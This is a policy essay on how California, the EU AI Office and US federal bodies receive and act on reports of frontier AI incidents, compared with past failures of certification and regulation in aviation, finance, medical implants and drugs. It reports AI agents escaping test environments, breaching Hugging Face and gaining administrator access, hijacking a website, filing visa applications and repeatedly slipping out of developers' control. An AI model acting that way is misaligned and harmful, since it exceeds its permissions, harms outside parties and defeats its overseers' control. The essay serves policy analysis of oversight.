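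With misuse, the most useful near misses may be attempts that a developer's safeguards blocked. A company can see a user trying repeatedly to get help with a pathogen, and other companies would benefit from knowing which methods the user tried. But developers can't see these attempts when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. For biological weapons, the first visible event could be an outbreak. Governments therefore can't rely mainly on incident reports, and also need evaluations, security for model weights and controls on laboratory materials.

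Loss of control is the hardest route to judge because it could be gradual or sudden. The 2026 incidents make the gradual version look more plausible, since models misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to catch. But these incidents do not rule out a model that has learned to wait until people can no longer catch it. To get a warning of that case, developers would have to give the model realistic opportunities to misbehave where it could do no damage, and check whether its reasoning and internal states match its good behaviour.

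## Can governments act on what they are told?

Officials' power to act on a company's report of a near miss depends on which office receives it. California's emergency office can read the report and pass it on. The European AI Office can ask for more information and order changes. The US federal government is still working out where such reports should go.

| Question | California | European Union | US federal government |
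| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reads the report? | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | Officials are still designing a reporting system |
| Can the reader demand more information? | No, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Yes, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer | The task force has named no such power |
| Can it order a fix? | Only a court can | Yes | No general power |
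| Can it stop a release? | Only a court can | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No general power |
| Can it halt internal use? | Only a court can | Doubtful, if the model is not on the market | No general power |

### California's two offices

Developers in California file reports through a portal that Cal OES runs under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Specialists in computer break-ins are better placed to understand an event like the Hugging Face breach than to judge whether a model deceived its developer or could help someone make a pathogen. The office has hired at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, but SB 53 doesn't set a minimum staff size or require any particular expertise.

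California's Office of Emergency Services has little to read so far. If six large developers each send a summary of their internal-use risks every three months, the office receives 24 a year, plus any incident reports. Checking the summaries is much harder. If a company reports that its own agents pose little risk, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, question the engineers or visit the company.

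The office can share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. The list does not include other developers, New York or the European Union. Officials could still issue a general warning that leaves out the report. They can already reach local governments, because the center enrols Californian public bodies free of charge in a national network that shares warnings about cyber threats.

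The public cannot obtain the reports. Legislators and the governor can receive them, but CalMatters noted that companies may first have redacted whatever they consider a trade secret. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this secrecy with California's older data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose that they have lost people's data. If an AI agent breaks into a company, that company may therefore have to tell the public even though the agent's developer does not.

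Secrecy makes compliance hard to judge, even for legislators. On 10 August 2026, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The agenda in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) set aside 50 minutes for Anthropic and OpenAI, and another 40 for the Office of Emergency Services and a security company to share. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, Mission Local reported.

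Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, so her doubt matters most for the confidential reporting duties, because officials can't inspect a company's logs to see whether a report is missing.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has more people and far more authority. In 2025 the European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including engineers, lawyers and economists. Many work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting AI in Europe, so the number who could analyse a frontier incident is much smaller. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists that can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

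Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Article 93 then lets it require the provider to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. A provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine even if the office hasn't proved that the model was dangerous.

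The Act's weak point is the internal use of models. Its duties apply to models on the European market, and its preamble excludes a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion could cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the European authorities anyway. If OpenAI had refused to stop such tests, the AI Office could have argued that an attack on another company is no longer internal use, but OpenAI would have had a serious counterargument. The powers to enforce these duties are only four months old, so nobody has tested whether the exclusion would apply in such a case.

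### What a fine is worth

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold earns

$500 million ÷ 365 = $1.37 million a day,

so the maximum fine equals about 17 and a half hours of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it equals 26 minutes. The European maximum of 3% of turnover equals 11 days of revenue for any company large enough for the percentage to apply.

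Invented numbers show what this means for a decision to hide a problem. Suppose that a developer with $20 billion in revenue could release a model two weeks earlier by not reporting an incident, and that each day is worth $10 million. Concealment then earns it $140 million. If the authorities have a 25% chance of finding out, a fine deters the company only if it exceeds

$140 million ÷ 0.25 = $560 million.

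The maximum European fine for this company would be $600 million, which is just enough. To reach the required amount, California would have to prove 560 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

Several other incentives could each influence a large developer more than SB 53's penalty does. If a court stopped the company in this example from testing or releasing models for two weeks, that would also cost it $140 million, as much as 140 maximum fines. The company might lose customers and employees too. Governments can reward companies that report, for instance by limiting their liability, as federal officials recommended in November, or by buying AI only from developers that report incidents promptly.

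### California's case against OpenAI

The strongest enforcement so far has come from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said at the time that his team was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

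On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law and a nineteenth-century public nuisance statute. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs of escape for weeks, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

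The most important number in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office, in response to its questions, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By 20 October the company had publicly described 21 cases. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since one published case could involve several losses of control. But the state had not received the total under SB 53 or from the company's own disclosures.

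Bonta's office says it still lacks the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. But an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) said the company had engaged "constructively" with the office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

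Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty for these violations under SB 53, while nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop a dangerous activity. The state could still use SB 53 violations in the case, because the unfair competition law lets it rely on breaches of other statutes. Penalties under the unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation, but they can add up because courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation.

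The suit shows that a state can seek to stop dangerous tests without a new AI law, but Bonta's lawyers have to persuade a judge that the tests are a nuisance. The AI Office, by contrast, can require a provider to reduce a risk, and it is then up to the company to challenge the order.

Others with less leverage had asked OpenAI for information. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced a joint demand from 15 states (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Mission Local reported that members of Congress also asked for key records, "to little avail". Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the breach.

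### The federal response, from Mythos to the auditors

Concern about escaping models predates the breach. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos succeeded, then also built its own route to the wider internet. The White House also considered vetting new models that year.

Federal plans for handling AI incidents were still at an early stage that spring. On 14 May, officials at NIST presented *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides that distinguished attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from incidents in which misuse or a malfunction of AI causes harm. The officials planned separate work on each and asked the audience whether existing guidance was sufficient.

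President Trump and the leaders of six developers signed their accord on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The accord contained four commitments without dates. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. US stockbrokers have such a body, but federal law requires most of them to join, and a government regulator supervises it.

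The task force acted for the first time that week. Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October that its model had submitted visa applications. Aydogan reported that by the next day the task force had declared that companies must disclose and fix such incidents as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

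At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and vice chair of the task force, will build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

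The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

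| Federal step | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accord with six developers | 29 September | None; Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| Instruction to disclose and fix incidents | 9 October | The task force calls it an obligation but has named no penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on control incidents | October | Voluntary |
| Michael's reporting system | In preparation | Undecided |
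| Deadline to hire outside auditors | 31 December | Voluntary, with no penalty for missing it |

A task force's announcement does not by itself create a legal duty for private companies. That takes a statute, or an order or rule based on one. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The administration could try using the Act again if companies ignored the task force's October instruction.

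For now, the instruction relies on pressure. A developer that hid an incident from the director of national intelligence and a senior defence official would risk its government contracts and a public attack from the president. That risk may be enough to make a large American company report an incident it has already recognised. It is less likely to settle a dispute over whether an event counts as an incident, because the company would be interpreting a short statement instead of a legal definition.

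The administration does not appear to approve releases in practice either. Neither the accord nor the October instruction requires a developer to wait for permission. Federal testers examine some models before release, with the developers' agreement. Officials could privately ask a company to delay a model, and it might agree to stay on good terms, so the public record may understate their influence. A company that refused would not break any licensing law.

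So far, developers themselves have made most decisions to halt work. OpenAI paused an unreleased model in July after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But KQED also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they crossed certain red lines. As those promises weaken, it matters more whether a government can order a halt.

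### Official action and the next model

Officials responded to the incidents of 2026 at very different speeds.

| Incident | Official response | Time after the developer's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July | Fifteen states demand information, 3 August | 13 days |
| Hugging Face breach | California legislative hearing, 10 August | 20 days |
| Hugging Face breach | California serves a subpoena, end of September | About 10 weeks |
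| Hugging Face breach | California sues, 16 November | 118 days |
| Visa applications, which Anthropic disclosed to the State Department on 8 October | Federal instruction to disclose incidents, by 9 October | 1 day |

Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks. A developer working at that pace could release a new model by the time a subpoena arrived, and be close to releasing another before the state filed a lawsuit. A ruling could take years. An order about one model would probably be out of date by then, although an order about how a company isolates and monitors its tests could still be useful.

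In the visa case, the government answered within a day, but that answer came about five months after the model's first application, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone told the government. The answer was also a statement, which officials can write much faster than they can build a working reporting system. The task force's 120 days to settle its approach are also longer than the ten weeks between the two Mythos models.

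Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough to fit between model releases. If a company released models ten weeks apart, discovered an incident on the day of the first release and reported it 15 days later, officials would have about eight weeks to act before the second release. They could use that time only if the company noticed the incident promptly and the office that received the report had the power to order action. California's deadline currently saves a few weeks, but months can be lost before a company notices an incident or after it reports one.

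### Learning fast, from what companies choose to tell

There is good evidence that agencies are learning. In May, NIST officials were asking how to define an AI incident. By October, their agency had helped publish the federal definition of a control incident. Within a few months of opening an investigation, California's attorney general obtained a count of more than 80 losses of control. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The state now knows much more about what an update should cover than it did when the law passed.

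The agencies also depend heavily on companies for their facts. OpenAI told them who was behind the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told them who had filed the visa applications. When a company did not volunteer information, journalists sometimes uncovered it before the agencies did. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when the company's agents hijacked a German website. The count of 80 also comes from OpenAI, and Bonta's office cannot yet check it.

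The new federal arrangements could increase this dependence. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. This may spread information quickly, because the Forum already runs a confidential exchange among its members. But two of the accord's signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, were not members when the Forum published its proposals in May. Officials who hear about incidents through an industry body also need a way to learn what it has omitted.

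Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different abilities. Officials have become better at knowing what to ask but have gained fewer ways to check the answers. The same imbalance appears in most of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, which were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

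An agency would depend much less on companies' candour if it could discover incidents before a developer, victim or reporter revealed them. The European AI Office comes closest to having this ability. In the United States, the nearest equivalent would be an outside auditor with access to a developer's logs and a duty to report its findings to the government.

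## Do modest rules make people complacent or lead to stronger rules?

Officials may feel reassured by what a company tells them even when they cannot check it. Critics of the AI laws expect this reassurance to make people careless and delay better laws, while supporters expect modest laws to lead to stronger ones. AI rules are too new to show who is right on their own, but there is evidence from other industries, where some certified products turned out to be dangerous.

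When a certificate leads others to stop checking a product, it does harm only if the certifier catches fewer serious flaws than they would have caught. Suppose that without a certifier, customers and foreign regulators would catch 30% of the flaws and miss 70%. If an official certifier catches 80% and everyone else stops checking, 20% get through. Now suppose the certifier catches only 20%. If the others keep checking independently, 56% get through (0.8 × 0.7), but if they stop, 80% get through, which is worse than having no certificate.

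### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as the latest variant of a much older aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the crashes killed 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when it seemed to be climbing too steeply. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the plane's tail about four times as far, and some of the FAA staff responsible for assessing the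 plane did not know about the change.

Boeing employees carried out much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this checking said they had felt undue pressure. The committee's final findings, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), included "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

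Airlines, pilots and foreign regulators all relied on the certificate. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of their manual. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis. China, the European Union and others then grounded the plane before the FAA did, and several foreign regulators examined the repairs themselves instead of relying on the FAA's review.

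Having no certification would probably have been worse. Boeing would still have been racing Airbus, and few airlines could have examined the flight software themselves. But the certification rules also gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. If the plane had differed too much from its predecessor, pilots would have needed simulator training, and Boeing had promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if that happened. AI developers would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a small update if major updates required new tests.

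### The stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies at the centre of American housing finance, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator checked every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. By their reported figures, both passed comfortably for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

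In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of the test to find out what had gone wrong. The regulator had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated the estimates. For late 2007, its model implied that about 0.5% of the companies' standard mortgages would default within two years. The true figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

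The crisis in the test was also too mild. In it, house prices rose slightly for two and a half years and then fell by 11%, but actual prices fell by almost 18%. The test also covered only loans the companies already had, although more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. An AI evaluation has the same limit if officials use it to judge a developer whose next model is a few weeks away.

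The test did reassure some experts. When it began, three economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. But investors also had reason to feel safe because they expected the government to rescue the companies. The test didn't reassure everyone, and a 2006 Cato Institute paper proposed higher capital requirements and a better stress test.

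In this case, people might have been better off without the certificate. The test added no capital because the companies also had to meet a stricter fixed minimum. From 2003 to 2007, the test never required Freddie Mac to hold more than 2%, while the fixed minimum ranged from 3% to 4.5%. Frame and colleagues argue that the test became a "compliance exercise" and, together with the expected rescue, weakened the companies' incentive to manage their own risks.

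A better test would have been more useful than none. With fresh data and a few extra variables, such as borrowers' credit scores, the model would have shown a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the regulator had also assumed a fall in house prices as bad as the real one, the model would have shown the shortage by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

The law required the regulator to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce, so the companies could plan around the formula, and the regulator could change it only through a cumbersome formal procedure. The regulator also depended on Congress for its budget, and the companies spent $172 million on lobbying over ten years. By contrast, investors widely trusted a 2009 stress test of 19 large American banks, partly because the Treasury had money ready for any bank that fell short. An AI evaluation would also be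 more credible if a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a delayed release.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a certificate from an approved private body to sell breast implants in the European Union. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, which reviewed its design documents and quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. TÜV never examined PIP's purchasing records or tested the implants.

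For most of that period, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which staff hid before the visits. Surgeons in dozens of countries relied on the certificate, and roughly 300,000 women received the implants. A British expert group later found that PIP implants ruptured about twice as often as those of other brands, but found no evidence that the silicone was toxic.

Reports of harm corrected the certifier's mistake. French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures to the national regulator, whose inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010. A certificate and a reporting system can therefore protect against each other's failures, but only if somebody with the power to inspect follows up the reports.

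Surgeons could not have analysed the silicone themselves, so abolishing the certificate would have removed one weak check without creating another. A better comparison is the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP's factory in 2000, found serious faults in how the company made a different type of implant, and kept that implant off the American market. European law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The AI developers that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as PIP did, so governments have good reason to ask whether those auditors can arrive without warning and examine the original logs.

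### Has anyone relaxed about AI?

Rules can make people complacent only if they would otherwise be vigilant. A company that pays for access to a frontier model can't inspect its weights or training, so a published safety framework replaces few checks that the company would otherwise make. Legislators, regulators and the developers' own staff could relax their scrutiny much more.

Disclosure sometimes makes the person disclosing less careful. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers knew that the guessers would be told about this conflict of interest, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. They may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. But in 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could avoid a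 conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Neither experiment resembles a company deciding whether to release a model, but together they suggest that disclosure works better when the company can easily remove the problem it would have to admit.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI safety disclosures change public trust or make developers more careful. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted safety guardrails. The poll did not cover the effect of disclosure laws, but its results do not suggest that the public is complacent.

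Researchers could test the effect on the public by showing half of a random sample a developer's transparency report, then asking everyone in the sample how safe they think the developer's models are. The effect on companies would be much harder to measure, because the full duties apply to only a handful of them.

The evidence on whether modest rules make officials complacent is mixed. Governor Newsom's office answered criticism of his veto by pointing to SB 53, as critics of weak laws would have predicted. But California's attorney general still investigated OpenAI and sued it. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests too quickly in July, but no public evidence suggests that the company's published framework or the state's law had reassured them.

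The clearest example of false assurance is how people described SB 53. In September 2025, *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, listed "loss of model control" among the events that companies would have to report within 15 days. The law requires such a report only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. Anyone who relied on the press release would have expected the law to require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

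### From the veto to the federal bills

The sequence of laws began with SB 1047, a strong bill that failed. It would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the dangers it was meant to address were "hypothetical", Mission Local reported. In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected to "stringent standards" for even the basic functions of large systems and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, according to Kiowa County Press.

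The next bills were milder partly because of the fight over SB 1047. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills that focused on transparency and departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

SB 53 therefore did not displace SB 1047, which had already been vetoed. The veto probably delayed audits, since those under SB 1047 would have begun two years before those in Illinois. The table shows that legislators kept working on AI laws after SB 53, which is evidence against the idea that it delayed a stronger law by making them feel they had finished.

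| Date | Step | What it added | Had the Hugging Face breach become public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Incident reports and published safety frameworks | No |
| March 2026 | New York's final RAISE Act | A 72-hour deadline | No |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | National duties, with a three-year bar on some state laws | No |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | No |
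| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in Congress | A federal power to suspend models | Yes, for a week |
| By November 2026 | Australian proposal | A duty to report AI incidents | Yes |
| 19 November 2026 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies | Yes |
| 3 December 2026 | MONITOR Act in the Senate | Approval before release | Yes |

The strongest evidence for the supporters' view predates the breach. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and then added stricter requirements. Illinois legislators acted before anyone had disclosed the attack, so they could not have been reacting to it. CSIS also saw signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

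The breach had less influence on the FRONTIER Act than the dates suggest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft included only a voluntary federal programme for testing models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

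The July bill was much tougher. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary published by the Canary Institute, reports that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and made a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one in internal use.

But the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, one day after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the draft, so they probably wrote most of the new provisions before they knew whose agents were responsible.

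The breach clearly influenced later proposals in Congress. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that by late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing AI agents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited "rogue collusive AI agents" as a warning three months before introducing the MONITOR Act. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition told senators that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also cited recent incidents when they released their outline, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

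These legislators learned about the incidents almost entirely from voluntary or outside disclosures, which counts against the idea that SB 53 would generate the evidence for stronger laws. But the law did give federal drafters definitions to borrow and an obvious gap to close. When California said that the breach fell below its threshold, it became clear why a bill should cover a loss of control that injures nobody.

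Australia's government proposed a reporting rule after OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, which suggests that an incident can also prompt a government to act even if it has no earlier law of this kind.

### What the three federal bills would let a regulator do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

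| Bill | Who would test models | What distinguishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The least prescriptive; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence: developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use, and liability for harm that models do to outsiders |

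The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill that addresses how fast AI develops. It would let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how quickly their models' abilities grow or the resources they put into development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because these powers would let the center restrict development directly, they address the criticism that more information won't make anyone stop.

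Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A developer that released a new model every ten weeks could release seven successors to its current model before then.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators said that none of their main AI bills was moving either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). This Congress ends in early January, when pending bills lapse, so sponsors will have to introduce theirs again.

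### How a federal law could close the door

A weak federal law may prevent states from passing stronger ones, while a weak state law leaves every other legislature free to do so. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. The draft would have replaced state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for safe models or for their evaluators, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgement.

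Hashim warned that such a law could prevent stronger regulation. It would do so more directly than through legislative fatigue, because its text would bar states from acting. Hashim also said the draft had good provisions on security and containment failures. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

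American chemical law shows that such a design can last 40 years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that any restriction on a chemical was the least burdensome one that would work. In 1991 a court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos because the agency had not met that standard. The agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals under the act before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

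### How American drug law grew stronger

The supporters' best precedent is drug law. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly a labelling law. It banned adulterated and misbranded medicines and required makers to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine, but it did not require them to test a drug before selling it.

Officials learned the act's limits by enforcing it. In 1933 they put together an exhibition of harmful products that were still legal and helped draft a replacement, which stalled in Congress. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol, without testing the mixture's safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the company had mislabeled it an "elixir", which legally implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring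 companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The 1938 law then helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies worldwide. The manufacturer applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. The drug never went on general sale there. However, the manufacturer had given samples to doctors, and the drug harmed a small number of American babies.

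In 1962 the thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass another stalled bill, which required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, but Congress required proof of effectiveness largely because Senator Estes Kefauver had already been campaigning on that subject. In both cases, the bill passed because of a disaster, but earlier work by officials and legislators determined much of what the new law contained.

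Drug law was slow to get stronger, though. Congress took 32 years to move from labelling rules to requiring proof of safety, and another 24 to require proof of effectiveness. The FDA also had the advantage that it could see and seize the products it regulated. California's emergency office can't examine a model, so it will learn more slowly from a weak law than the FDA did.

Going without a modest law does not guarantee a stronger one later. Schiff points to social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves for a decade and, in his view, failed. A modest law is a better start than self-regulation if it lets officials see the problem up close and leaves other legislatures free to go further. The state AI laws are much better at leaving legislatures that freedom than at showing officials the problem.

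Reformers had a drug safety bill ready in 1933, four years before deaths from a poisonous medicine persuaded Congress to pass one. The AI incidents of 2026 led to stronger bills even though no one died, but Congress has not yet voted on them.
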